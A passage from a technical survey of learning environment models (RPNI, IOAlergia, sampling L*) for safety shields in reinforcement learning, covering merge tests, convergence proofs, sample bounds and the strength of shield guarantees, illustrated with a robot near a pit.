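Waga and colleagues also treat randomness as actions of the environment in their other benchmarks. In a grid with two robots, the random moves of the second robot are environment actions. In a taxi simulation, hitting a barrier can break the car, and each hit makes a breakdown at the next one more likely. The breakdown is an environment action called "Break", so the automaton stays deterministic even though the probability of a breakdown changes. They removed randomness that they could not observe as environment actions. In the car-racing benchmark,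 for example, they fixed the seed of the random-number generator that draws the course.

The method applies only where the log can record chance events separately from the agent's actions. It also leaves fewer examples of each case, because the tank's controller has two actions but six pairs of action and chance event can occur in a state, and the learner needs examples of each pair.

The automaton also omits how often each response occurred. If the robot's log records slips as actions of the environment, a single slip from a dry edge makes the shield block "go" there permanently. A designer who wants the shield to allow "go" at dry edges needs a model with probabilities.

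### IOAlergia: merging by counts

IOAlergia learns deterministic labelled MDPs. Mao, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012) as an extension of Alergia, an algorithm for Markov chains, which have no actions. IOAlergia uses the same tree and colours as RPNI but differs from it in three ways.

The first is in the tree, where each node stands for a trace of observations and actions and is labelled with the trace's last observation. The tree also stores the number of runs $f(s,a,o)$ that begin with trace $s$, continue with action $a$ and then return observation $o$, and $f(s,a)$ is the sum of these counts over all observations. Runs with the same actions but different outcomes lie on different branches, and the counts record how many runs followed each branch.

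The second difference is the condition for a merge. Two nodes $q$ and $r$ are compatible if they have the same label, if for every action $a$ and observation $o$ they pass the same test as two cells in the sampling version of L\*, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $\alpha$,

$$\left|\frac{f(q,a,o)}{n_1}-\frac{f(r,a,o)}{n_2}\right| < \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2}{\varepsilon}},$$

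with $n_1=f(q,a)$ and $n_2=f(r,a)$, and if every pair of matching successors is compatible too. The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. If one of the nodes has no data for an action, the comparison for that action counts as passed. As in RPNI, a lack of evidence leads to a merge.

Third, merging adds up the counts. The learner redirects the blue node's incoming edge to the red node, then folds the blue node's successors into the red node's. When no blue nodes are left, it divides each count by the total for its state and action. If the final counts for "go" in some state are 882 for "floor" and 18 for "pit", their probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02.

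The algorithm keeps two copies of the tree. It merges nodes in one and takes the counts for the tests from the other, which never changes. Von Berg and Aichernig explain that the test requires independent samples, and that samples are no longer independent after a merge. As a result, the tests cannot combine visits to the same place at different points of a run. If a run consists only of crossings, there are 32 ways to reach its fifth edge by choosing "left" or "right" each time, and each has its own node with its own small count. The final probabilities do pool all these visits, because folding adds their counts.

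Some actions may be unavailable in some states. Mao and colleagues allow the learning data to include attempts at these actions, which leave the state unchanged and return a special error symbol. The tree stores counts of these symbols as it does for other observations, so the learner does not merge a state where an action always fails with one where it works, provided the data contains enough attempts.

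An action that never occurs in a state of the merged model has no transition probabilities there. During training, Tappler and colleagues assume that such an action leaves the robot in the same state. For the permanent shield used after training, they propose assuming that it leads to an unsafe state, so that the shield blocks actions the log does not cover in that state. Applying this rule during training would stop the agent from exploring.

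### A merge that opens the wet edge

Suppose the designer has a log of the robot's runs, each of which ends after one attempt at "go" or "back" from an edge. "Back" always led to the floor. The log has 900 attempts at "go" from the dry edge, reached by "left", and 18 of them led to falls. It has 10 attempts at "go" from the wet edge, reached by "right", and 3 of them led to falls. The designer uses $\varepsilon=0.05$, the default in von Berg and Aichernig's library.

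The dry edge cannot merge with the root because their labels differ, so it turns red. The learner then compares the wet edge with it. The observed rates of falling are 0.30 and 0.02, a gap of 0.28. The square root in the formula is 1.358, and the bound is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{900}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\right)\times 1.358 \approx 0.47.$$

The gap lies below the bound, so the learner merges the two edges. The merged state has 21 falls in 910 attempts, an estimated risk of 0.023. With $\lambda=0.95$ and $h=1$ as before, the shield allows "go" at any risk up to 0.05, so it lets the robot cross wet edges where the true risk is 0.30. With 12 falls in 40 attempts on the wet edge, the gap is the same but the bound is 0.26, so the learner keeps the two edges separate and the shield blocks "go" on the wet one.

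| Dry edge: tries, falls | Wet edge: tries, falls | Gap | Bound | Estimated risk | The shield allows "go" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900, 18 | 10, 3 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.023 for both | on both edges |
| 900, 18 | 40, 12 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.02 and 0.30 | on dry edges only |
| 10, 0 | 900, 270 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.297 for both | on neither edge |

If the observed rates stay at 0.02 and 0.30, the test separates the edges from the 34th wet attempt on. Even unlimited data on the dry edge would only lower this number to 24. In the first row the shield allows these wet attempts, so the learner corrects the error after roughly seven more falls. In the last row the shield blocks "go" everywhere, so the robot never crosses again and collects no data that could correct the error, as in the corridor with RPNI.

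If the wet edge had a fall rate of 0.07, which is still too high for this shield to allow, IOAlergia would still merge the two edges after 900 attempts on each. The merged state would have a risk of 0.045, so the shield would allow "go" on both edges even though the traces would contain 81 falls.

A moisture sensor would prevent this by giving the two edges different labels, so the learner could not merge them, whatever the counts. The estimate of the wet edge's risk would then be rough, because it would use only that edge's ten attempts, but the 900 dry attempts would no longer dilute it.

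### Choosing the threshold of the test

The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits the probability that one comparison wrongly separates two nodes that belong together. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a wider bound, more merges and a smaller model. The formula does not limit the probability of wrongly merging two nodes that differ, which is the dangerous error on the wet edge. Raising $\varepsilon$ helps little there because, with only 10 wet attempts, even $\varepsilon=0.5$ gives a bound of 0.29 and the edges still merge.

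Mao and colleagues choose $\varepsilon$ by trying many values and keeping the model with the best score on the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\log P_A(S)-\tfrac{1}{2}\,|A|\log N,$$

where $P_A(S)$ is the probability that model $A$ gives to the data, $|A|$ is the number of states times the number of actions times the number of observations, and $N$ is the number of symbols in the data. For their simulated slot machine, the best values depended on the amount of data. In the shortest game, with 160,000 symbols, anything from 0.002 to 0.155 gave the best score. In the longest game, with 5 million, the range was 0.00006 to 0.004, far below the usual 0.05.

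This criterion favors models that fit all the data well with few states, and it gives no extra weight to accidents. In the robot's world, a separate state for the wet edge adds 12 parameters (four actions times three observations), which carries a penalty of about 51 points for a log of this size. With 40 wet attempts and 12 falls, the separate risk estimates improve the first term by only about 20 points. A designer who tuned $\varepsilon$ this way would get the merged model and an open wet edge, although the default setting keeps the edges apart. The extra state would improve the score only after well over 100 wet attempts.

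Von Berg and Aichernig show the same weakness on a car alarm that fails to register one in ten door closings while the car is locked. They gave several algorithms the same 200 traces of 10 to 20 random actions. IOAlergia's model was off by only one state, because it had merged too aggressively, which they call "a known problem in low data scenarios". When the learner scored merges as EDSM does and tested each node against the whole group it would join, its only mistake was to merge the armed state with the fault and the armed state without it. They got the same result by adding a rule from domain knowledge to IOAlergia that forbids merges between nodes that differ in whether the car is locked or open. In a safety model, such a merge hides the rare fault that the shield is meant to guard against.

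### Why hidden state can make the model larger

In a deterministic environment, an observation function that leaves out detail can make the model smaller but never larger, because each environment state fixes all later outputs and the smallest Mealy machine needs at most one state for each. In a stochastic environment, leaving out detail can make the model larger. In the gridworlds of Tappler and colleagues, for example, the observations leave out the coordinates. If a slip can take the agent to either of two tiles that look alike, the trace no longer determines the tile. A deterministic model then needs a state for a mixture, such as "on tile A with probability 0.8, on tile B with probability 0.2", and may need another state for the new mixture after the next move.

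The usual name for an environment of this kind is a partially observable MDP: an ordinary MDP together with an observation function that may give several states the same observation. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2022), who use IOAlergia to help agents in such environments in *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models*, define the mixtures as beliefs. A belief $b$ gives each environment state its probability after the trace so far. After action $a$ and observation $o$, every state $s'$ that has observation $o$ gets the new probability

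$$b'(s')=\frac{\sum_{s} b(s)\,P(s,a)(s')}{P(o\mid b,a)},$$

where the denominator is the probability of seeing $o$ at all. The beliefs are the states of a new, deterministic labelled MDP. It is the model that IOAlergia approximates when the observations hide something, and it can be infinite even when the environment is small.

Their example is a vending machine with five states that sells tea or coffee. The first coin sets it to one of the two, but it beeps either way, so the setting is hidden. Each further coin may change the setting. With one choice of probabilities, a second coin makes tea and coffee equally likely and further coins leave them equally likely, so the belief model is finite. With another choice, a coffee setting never changes, while a tea setting stays with probability 0.2 and otherwise switches to coffee. Each further coin then makes tea five times less likely but never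 impossible, so the belief model has infinitely many states.

The same can happen to the robot. Suppose a hidden coin toss at the start of each run makes all edges dry or all edges wet. The environment needs six states: the start, a floor and an edge for each kind of weather, and the pit. At the first edge the risk of "go" is 0.16, the average of 0.02 and 0.30. Each successful crossing is evidence for dry weather, so the risk at the next edge falls to 0.137 after one crossing, 0.115 after two, and 0.029 after ten. Every number of crossings therefore needs its own edge state. The shield would first allow "go" after seven successful crossings, when the risk falls to 0.044, but the robot can never make those crossings if the shield blocks the first attempt.

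A finite log can support only finitely many states, so IOAlergia merges states whose differences are too small for its test to detect. As the log grows, the test can distinguish more states, so the model can grow too. Tappler and colleagues give this as the more important of two reasons why some of their learned models had more states than the gridworld had tiles. The other is that IOAlergia's convergence guarantee holds only in the limit.

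One of the slot machines Mao and colleagues used had hidden state, and the model IOAlergia learned for it was smaller than the real one. The player chooses which of three reels to spin. The second reel has two kinds of bar that look identical but give different odds on the other reels. For a game of four spins, the true model has 510 states. The learned model has 437, the same number as the machine would have without the second kind of bar. When the first two reels show bars after two spins, the probability of a third bar is 0.05 with one kind and 0.30 with the other. In the learned model it is 0.071.

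Mao and colleagues compare this with the maximum of 0.30 and conclude that such conditional probabilities differ a lot from the true ones. The average is the fairer comparison, since the player cannot see which bar it is. The machine's published odds give an average of 0.075 if the first reel stopped before the second and 0.086 if it stopped after. An exact deterministic model would need a separate state for each order, and the test would need some 60,000 visits to each state to tell them apart. In longer games the learned value fell to between 0.03 and 0.05, which is too low for either kind of bar and must be partly sampling error.

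The learned risk of an action that a shield uses is therefore at best an average over the hidden states consistent with the trace. A designer can reduce the number of these states by adding detail to the observation function. In the gridworlds, adding coordinates would remove the hidden state and limit the model to one state per tile. But the agent would then have to explore each slippery tile separately, because the learner could no longer apply what it learned about one to others that look the same.

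## Theory: when learned models converge and how many samples they need

Missing data caused every wrong merge in the robot's models. Researchers have proved that RPNI, IOAlergia and the sampling version of L\* converge in the limit, meaning that the learned model becomes correct as the data grow without bound. But no theorem gives a sufficient amount of data, and a designer cannot tell from a log whether it contains enough.

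### RPNI: the log must contain the right runs

For RPNI, the condition is about which runs the log contains. Take the smallest correct Mealy machine for the environment. The short prefix of a state is the first action sequence that reaches it, counting shorter sequences before longer ones and going alphabetically within a length. A log contains a characteristic set if it meets two conditions:

- For every short prefix and every action, some run begins with that prefix followed by that action.
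- Let $u$ be a short prefix, and let $v$ be either another short prefix or a short prefix plus one action. If $u$ and $v$ lead to different states, the log contains some continuation $w$ after both of them, and the last outputs differ.

With such a log, RPNI returns the correct machine, and adding more runs to the log does not change this. As long as the model is correct so far, every red node is a short prefix and every blue node is a short prefix plus one action. If a red node and a blue node represent different states, the continuation $w$ contradicts merging them. If they represent the same state, nothing in the log can contradict the merge, because a deterministic machine produced the log.

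For the three-tile corridor, four runs are enough, provided each run ends when the robot falls:

- "back, go, go" stays on the floor.
- "go, back, go, go" stays on the floor.
- "go, go, back, go, go" ends in the pit.
- "go, go, go" ends in the pit.

The log in the previous section included "go, go, back" but not the two "go" actions after it, so the learner put the robot on the wrong tile. Filling this gap in the log requires the robot to fall.

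Characteristic sets are small. A machine with $n$ states and $k$ actions has at most $n(kn+1)$ pairs to separate, and each pair needs two runs of fewer than $2n$ actions. For 100 states and four actions, that is at most about 80,000 runs. But the definition refers to the true machine, so a designer who does not know the machine cannot check whether a log contains a characteristic set. Random exploration may also take far more than 80,000 runs to produce the required ones.

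### IOAlergia: the exact conditions

When Mao and colleagues introduced IOAlergia in 2012, they outlined a convergence result for agents that try every action infinitely often. The result also required that run lengths have no upper limit and not depend on what happens during the run. *Learning Deterministic Probabilistic Automata from a Model Checking Perspective* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the full proof and states the conditions more precisely.

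The main theorem assumes that the agent picks its actions uniformly at random and that a run ends after each step with a fixed probability. It also assumes that the environment is a deterministic labelled MDP. The learning target is the environment's canonical MDP, the smallest deterministic labelled MDP with the same behaviour. The test parameter shrinks with the number of runs $N$ as $\varepsilon_N = N^{-r}$.

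- If $r>2$, then with probability 1 the learned model has the correct structure for all but finitely many $N$. The structure consists of the states, their labels and the transitions that are possible.
- If $r\ge 1$, the probability that the structure is correct tends to 1. Errors may recur forever, but they become ever less likely.

Once the structure is correct, the estimated transition probabilities converge by the law of large numbers.

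The appendix replaces uniformly random actions with a more general requirement. The runs must be independent, and the number of samples at every node of the tree must grow at least in proportion to $N$. This is stronger than trying every action infinitely often. Suppose the robot explores less over time, as many reinforcement-learning agents do, and tries "go" from the wet edge with probability $1/i$ in run $i$. It never stops trying "go", but after a million runs it has done so only about 14 times. With $\varepsilon_N=1/N$, the bound in IOAlergia's test is then about 0.71, and it stays near that value because the logarithm in the formula grows as fast as the number of attempts. The gap between the two edges is only 0.28, so the learner keeps merging them however long the robot trains.

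An agent that learns from its earlier runs also violates the independence condition. Reinforcement learning commonly limits episode length, which violates another condition, but this does no harm if every state and every difference between states shows up within the limit. Episodes that end in an accident are less of a problem, because Mao and colleagues allow a run to stop in a final state that the designer can recognise by its label.

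The choice of $\varepsilon$ involves a trade-off. In the robot's log with 900 attempts at "go" from the dry edge, suppose the observed rates of falling stay at 0.02 and 0.30. Under the three choices of $\varepsilon$, the learner separates the wet edge after roughly these numbers of attempts:

| Choice of $\varepsilon$ | Guarantee under the theorem's conditions | Wet attempts before separation | Falls from the wet edge by then |
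|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.05 | None | 34 | 10 |
| $1/N$ | Probability of a correct structure tends to 1 | 80 | 25 |
| Slightly below $1/N^2$ | Correct for all but finitely many $N$ | 200 | 60 |

The choice with the strongest guarantee lets the robot fall six times as often before the shield blocks the wet edge. Mao and colleagues warn more generally that very small values of $\varepsilon$ can produce models with far too few states when data are limited, and they suggest that $1/N$ may be preferable in practice. A fixed $\varepsilon$ tends to produce too many states, because the tree keeps growing and each new comparison has the same chance of a false alarm. When Mao and colleagues fixed $\varepsilon$ at 0.5 in a slot-machine experiment, the number of learned states grew roughly as $N^{0.27}$ in a game of three rounds and as $N^{0.4}$ in a game of five, where $N$ here is the number of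 recorded symbols.

If the environment hides part of its state, there may be no finite model for IOAlergia to converge to. Muškardin and colleagues state that IOAlergia converges to the canonical MDP underlying the traces, but their vending machine example has infinitely many beliefs and no finite canonical MDP.

### Why the proof works

The algorithm decides which nodes to compare after seeing the data, which can invalidate a statistical test. For example, two tests of whether a coin is fair may each have an error rate of 5%, but someone who looks at the tosses and then picks the test more likely to reject will be wrong more often. Mao and colleagues avoid this problem by imagining a fixed infinite tree with a node for every possible trace. The data only add counts to this tree, and the proof covers every comparison that any data set could trigger.

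The proof then deals with the two possible errors separately.

Only a finite part of the tree matters for ruling out wrong merges. Let $m$ be the number of states, and choose one node for each. If two states differ, some continuation of at most $m^2$ steps distinguishes them, because the two runs can pass through only $m^2$ pairs of states. Every count in this finite region grows in proportion to $N$, while the bound in the test shrinks like $\sqrt{\ln N/N}$, so for large enough $N$, every real gap in the region exceeds the bound.

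**Wrong separations.** Each comparison of two equivalent nodes fails with probability at most $\varepsilon_N$. The number of relevant comparisons is at most a constant times the number of nodes that have data, which grows no faster than $N$. The expected number of wrong separations after $N$ runs is therefore at most a constant times $N\cdot N^{-r}$. For $r>2$, the sum of these bounds over all $N$ is finite, so the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that with probability 1 only finitely many data sets lead to such an error. The weaker result holds even at $r=1$ because the tree grows more slowly than $N$.

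Tappler and colleagues prove that the sampling version of L\* also converges to the canonical MDP. Because the learner chooses the actions, the guarantee does not depend on how thoroughly another agent explores, but it does require unlimited resets and the freedom to try every action. The fixed $\alpha=0.05$ in their experiments has the same drawback as a fixed $\varepsilon$, since two cells of the same state can fail the test by chance no matter how many samples they contain.

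### Why the proofs give no number

Each proof contains the phrase "from some $N$ onwards", and that $N$ depends on the environment. It is larger if two states differ only slightly, or if the trace that reveals the difference is rare. With random actions, the probability of a particular trace can shrink exponentially with its length, and the proof allows for traces longer than $m^2$ steps. Someone who knew the smallest difference between states and the probability of the rarest trace could derive a value for $N$ from the argument, but it would be enormous, and they would already need to know most of the model.

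A finite-sample result also needs a measure of how wrong a model is, and it is hard to find one for systems that run forever. Mao and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose true probability of heads is 0.5 and whose learned probability is 0.501. Over a long enough sequence of tosses, the share of heads is almost certain to be close to 0.5 under the true model and close to 0.501 under the learned one. For large $k$, the probability that at least 50.05% of the first $k$ tosses are heads is therefore near 0 under the true model and near 1 under the learned one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the distance between two distributions, is infinite for these two coins over infinite sequences. Mao and colleagues cite Jaeger and colleagues (2014) for impossibility results on finding a better measure.

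Convergence has been proved for each property separately. For every formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), its maximum and minimum probabilities over all choices of actions in the learned model converge to the true values, but the amount of data needed may differ from formula to formula. This is enough for a shield with a fixed horizon $h$, because the shield uses only finitely many safety values, one for each state and action.

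The correct structure matters most when there is no horizon, because even a tiny risk at every step then makes an eventual fall certain. A model must therefore not contain transitions into the pit that are impossible in reality. The theorem guarantees that the learned model has no such transitions in the limit.

The 2012 paper notes that the result does not carry over to PCTL, a logic whose formulas can contain probability thresholds. When a threshold equals the true probability, the estimate can converge to that value without ever settling on one side of it. If "go" had a true risk of exactly 0.05, the robot's shield could keep switching between allowing and blocking it.

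### A shield changes the data

The convergence results assume that the data eventually cover every action in every state, but a shield blocks some of those actions. In the corridor, two of the four runs in the characteristic set end in the pit, and a correct shield would prevent both. Waga and colleagues acknowledge that their log may not contain a characteristic set even in the limit.

They reply that the shield does not need the whole model. If the agent eventually tries every action the shield allows, and the episodes are long enough to cover all states, the log contains a characteristic set for the part of the environment that the agent can reach with allowed actions. They argue that a shield built from this log blocks all unsafe actions, and that the method is therefore safe in the limit.

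The argument is sound on one important point, that dangerous errors tend to correct themselves. This is because the learned model always reproduces the log and the shield treats actions without data as safe. If the shield allows an unsafe action, the agent will sooner or later take it and the log will record the violation. From then on, no model that fits the log can predict a safe outcome for that sequence of actions.

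But the model is corrected through accidents, and the argument puts no limit on their number. For example, two rooms may look the same, each with a lever that is harmless in the first room and fatal in the second. After one accident, the model marks the lever in the second room as dangerous. If another door also leads to that room, the log may not show which room is behind it. RPNI may then model it as the first room, and the shield will allow the lever again. The agent may need one accident for every transition into the second room.

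*Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025), a theoretical paper on learning computable functions from observations, describes a wider form of this problem. It notes that state merging becomes unreliable when the learner sees only a restricted set of inputs, because most states then remain indistinguishable. It proposes merging states only when there is enough evidence, which is also the idea behind the variant of Waga and colleagues. But it also proves that this greedy strategy cannot learn the full class of target machines in the limit, even from unrestricted inputs. The two algorithms differ, so the negative result does not apply directly to the shield, but the guarantee for RPNI does not automatically apply to a more cautious variant either.

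The reply also covers only safety. Under plain RPNI, the wrong merge leaves "back" as the only allowed action for the robot that starts next to the pit. The log already covers that part of the world completely, so the shield meets the condition and is safe, but the robot can never go anywhere. Counting untried actions as safe does not help, because the merge has given the model a transition for "go".

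Finally, the argument assumes a fixed shield. In their method, the shield depends on the log and also determines which runs are logged. Each rebuild can therefore change which part of the environment the agent can reach with allowed actions, so the argument applies only once the shield stops changing.

With a probabilistic model, permanently blocking an action in some state also stops its counts there from growing, which violates the condition that every count grow in proportion to $N$. Suppose the designer builds the first shield for the robot after ten attempts at "go" from the dry edge. The true risk is 0.02, but with probability $1-0.98^{10}$, or about 18%, the robot has fallen at least once. The estimated risk is then at least 0.10, above the shield's limit of 0.05. The shield therefore blocks "go" at the dry edge, and no new data can correct the estimate. If the estimate had been too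 low, the robot would have kept crossing and the estimate would have improved.

A designer could restore the condition by switching the shield off in a fixed share of runs, but this would lead to accidents. If the robot tried "go" from the wet edge in 1% of its runs, it would fall there about three times in every 1,000 runs for as long as training continued.

### Two calculations

The convergence theorems give no sample sizes, but two simple calculations show how the data requirement arises. The first is about estimating a probability, and the second is about finding a danger at all.

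Suppose the designer wants to know the probability of one transition to within 0.05 with 99% confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate from $n$ independent visits is off by $t$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this to 0.01 with $t=0.05$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 200}{2\cdot 0.05^2} \approx 1{,}060.$$

The number of visits needed rises slowly with the size of the model. Getting all of 100 such probabilities right, again with 99% confidence, takes 1,981 visits for each, less than twice as many as a single probability needs. The number rises much faster with precision. Limiting the error to 0.01 takes 26,492 visits even for a single probability.

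A margin of 0.05 is also too wide for the robot, because with an estimated risk of 0.02 the true risk could be as high as 0.07, above the shield's limit of 0.05. When accidents are rare, a calculation that uses their rarity gives a tighter bound. If the robot crosses 90 times without falling, the designer can conclude with 99% confidence that the risk is below 0.05, because 90 attempts at an action with a risk of 0.05 would all succeed with probability $0.95^{90}$, which is just under 1%. At the dry edge, where the true risk is 0.02, the robot would cross 90 times without falling only about 16% of the time.

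These numbers count visits to a state, and each visit may take many episodes. Suppose there are four actions and a dangerous state can be reached only by one particular sequence of ten. An agent that acts uniformly at random performs this sequence at the start of an episode with probability $4^{-10}$, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. It needs about 4.8 million episodes to have a 99% chance of reaching the state at least once, and on average about 1.1 billion to visit it 1,060 times.

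The lock needs only about a dozen states if every wrong action returns the agent to the start. It also meets every condition of the IOAlergia theorem as long as the run lengths are random, so the learned model is certain to converge, but only after millions of episodes in which a shield built from it would not protect against the danger. A trained agent may reach the danger much sooner than a random one. If a reward lies along the same path, the agent learns to follow the sequence, and a shield built from the random runs will not stop it.

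The number of runs a learner needs depends heavily on what the agent can observe. If every correct step changed the observation, a learner could return to the furthest point it had reached and try a new action from there. With four actions at each of ten steps, it would find the danger within 40 runs.

### Bounds for finite samples

A probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theorem gives a number of samples after which, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned model's error is at most $\epsilon$. The goal is usually for this number and the running time to grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

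A small number of states does not guarantee that a probabilistic automaton can be learned efficiently. Kearns, Mansour and colleagues showed in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (1994) that an efficient learner for all such automata would also solve noisy parity, which is widely believed to be intractable. For example, suppose 20 switches are set at random in each run, and a lamp then indicates whether an odd number of switches in some hidden subset are on. The lamp is wrong one time in ten. An automaton with about 40 states can model this, since it only needs to remember, after each switch, whether the count in the subset so far is odd or even.

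A few hundred runs contain enough information to identify the subset, but no known algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of switches. A state-merging learner has trouble from the first switch. If that switch belongs to the subset, "odd so far" and "even so far" are different states, but the learner can see the difference in the lamp only by comparing runs that agree on the other 19 switches. Two random runs agree on all 19 with a probability of one in 524,288. The state is therefore hard to detect, much as in the ten-step lock.

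Clark and Thollard (2004), in *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata*, showed that a variant of state merging needs only polynomially many samples if the bound may also depend on two more quantities. The first is distinguishability. For a pair of states, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to the same string, and for an automaton it is the smallest such value over all pairs. With the 20 switches, it is below two in a million. The second is a limit on the expected length of the strings that the automaton generates from any state. The result measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which works here because these automata generate finite strings. Palmer and Goldberg (2007) later showed that the limit on length is unnecessary if one measures error by variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities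 that two distributions give to any event.

Regular decision processes add actions to these automata. The next observation and reward may depend on the whole history, but only through the state of a finite automaton that reads it, so the model is closely related to the deterministic labelled MDP. Ronca and De Giacomo (2021), in *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, proved that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy in such a process in polynomial time. Their bound depends on the number of states, on distinguishability, and on reachability, which measures how likely the exploring agent is to reach the hardest-to-reach states. In the ten-step lock, reachability is about one in a million, so even a polynomial bound is very large.

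*Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to learning from a fixed log. Its bound depends on how well the log covers the situations the optimal policy would encounter. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2024) replaces the usual notion of distinguishability with a measure based on formal languages, which reduces the number of samples needed in environments with a simple structure.

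A shield designer can use these bounds to find out which properties of an environment increase the number of samples needed to learn it, but the bounds do not certify a shield. The algorithms behind them differ from RPNI and IOAlergia in when they merge states. Computing the bounds also requires knowing quantities that describe the unknown environment. Finally, a near-optimal policy is near-optimal on average. If the agent reaches some state once in a million episodes, even a disastrous choice there hardly changes its expected reward, so the policy can be near-optimal even if the learner gets that state wrong, but a shield has to be right there.

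The results on learning from a fixed log suggest a quantitative version of the reply by Waga and colleagues. A log recorded under a shield contains plenty of data on allowed actions and little or none on blocked ones. It can therefore support a finite-sample bound for policies that take only allowed actions, provided it includes enough visits to the states those policies reach. It supports no such bound for a policy that takes a blocked action, so the designer cannot use it to check whether the shield was right to block that action.

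## Theory: what a shield built from a learned model guarantees

No theorem gives the accuracy of a model that RPNI or IOAlergia has learned from a particular log, so any proof about the resulting shield has to assume something about the model. Papers on shielding use the word "guarantee" for three claims of very different strength:

- Model claim: an agent that obeys the shield stays safe in the learned model.
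- Conditional claim: the agent stays safe in the environment if the learned model is right, in a sense that the proof defines.
- Confidence claim: the agent stays safe in the environment, and the data support this with a stated probability.

The claim about the model holds for every correctly computed shield, however inaccurate its model. Tappler and colleagues write that their shield computes "exact probabilities" of a violation, and these are exact for the learned MDP. When IOAlergia merges the robot's wet and dry edges, the learned risk of "go" is 0.023. The shield is correct to allow "go" in that model, although the real robot falls from a wet edge in three attempts out of ten. Tappler and colleagues state that their method cannot enforce absolute safety.

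Shields for known models support the conditional claim. Könighofer and colleagues stress in their review that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its world model. For example, the shield in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the risk below a fixed limit throughout training, provided the designer knows the safety-relevant transition probabilities. The confidence claim needs data and a statistical argument, as in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the second of which starts from a fixed data set.

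| Shield | What the designer supplies | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tappler and colleagues | Traces, observation function | Model claim |
| Waga and colleagues | Traces that include the environment's moves | Conditional claim: no violations |
| *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Heck and colleagues | Exact MDP | Conditional claim: limited risk for the whole run |
| *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* | States, samples, and either the transition graph or a minimum transition probability | Confidence claim |
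| *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* | States, fixed data set | Confidence claim |

Neither method in the last two rows learns its states from traces. Finding the states is the purpose of automata learning, and nobody can yet give a confidence level for that step.

### When the learned automaton abstracts the environment

Waga and colleagues prove the conditional claim for Mealy machines. They describe the environment as a machine $M$ whose input at each step is a pair, the agent's action and the environment's response. For the water tank, one such pair is "open" with "2 litres in, 0 out". The learned machine $M'$ reads the same pairs. $M'$ abstracts $M$ if, for every finite sequence of pairs on which $M$ has a run, $M'$ also has a run and gives the same output at every step.

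The theorem is that if $M'$ abstracts $M$, an agent that obeys the shield computed from $M'$ never violates the safety specification in $M$, whatever strategy the environment uses to pick its responses. This guarantee does not depend on the probabilities of those responses, so the tank's shield is equally safe whether 2 litres flow in during almost every second or during half of them.

The proof follows a single run. Take anything the shielded agent can experience in $M$. It is a sequence of pairs, so $M'$ has a run on the same sequence with the same outputs. The shield allowed each of the agent's actions, and the safety game behind the shield covered every response that $M'$ permits, so this run satisfies the specification in $M'$. The outputs are the same in $M$, and the specification depends only on inputs and outputs, so the run satisfies it there as well. (The argument needs a starting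 state inside the winning region. Otherwise the game gives the shield nothing to allow.)

As with a hand-written abstraction, extra responses in $M'$ only make the shield stricter, but a missing response or a wrong output can make it unsafe. In the three-tile corridor, RPNI's model put the robot one tile too far from the pit after "go, go, back", so the sequence "go, go, back, go, go" ends on the floor in the model but in the pit in reality. The shield allows this sequence, which is enough on its own to break the premise.

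The premise cannot be checked against the log, because RPNI's model always agrees with the log it was learned from. New runs can refute the premise but not confirm it, because the definition covers infinitely many sequences. If the longest recorded run has $n$ steps, a machine whose floor collapses at step $n+1$ fits all the data, and no model learned from those data would contain the collapse.

A complete test suite could answer the question for machines up to a chosen number of states. But such suites have the drawbacks described earlier, and a tester can choose only the agent's half of each input. In the tank, each of the four combinations of inflow and outflow has probability 0.25 while the valve is open. A test that needs 2 litres in and none out for ten consecutive seconds would get this sequence about once in a million attempts.

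The proof requires the model to agree with the environment only on the sequences that the shielded agent can produce, which is less than the definition requires. The model may therefore be badly wrong about places the shield never lets the agent reach. But this gives a designer little reassurance, because which places those are depends on the model itself.

### How errors in the probabilities reach the shield

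A useful theorem for probabilistic shields has to tolerate some error in the learned model, because finite data cannot guarantee that every transition probability is exactly correct. Suppose that the learned MDP has the same states as the environment and marks the same ones as unsafe. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the learned distribution $\hat P(s,a)$ differs from the true $P(s,a)$ by at most $d$ in total variation, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than $d$ between the two. The theorem should then bound the error in the safety values computed from the learned MDP.

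Let $\eta(s,k)$ be, as before, the best achievable probability of staying safe for $k$ more steps, and let $\hat\eta(s,k)$ be the same quantity in the learned model. Let $D_k$ be the largest gap between them over all states. With no steps left there is no gap, so $D_0=0$. For one action and $k$ steps, the difference splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{s'}P(s,a)(s')\,\eta(s',k-1)-\sum_{s'}\hat P(s,a)(s')\,\hat\eta(s',k-1)$$
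$$=\sum_{s'}\bigl(P-\hat P\bigr)(s,a)(s')\,\eta(s',k-1)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s,a)(s')\,\bigl(\eta-\hat\eta\bigr)(s',k-1).$$

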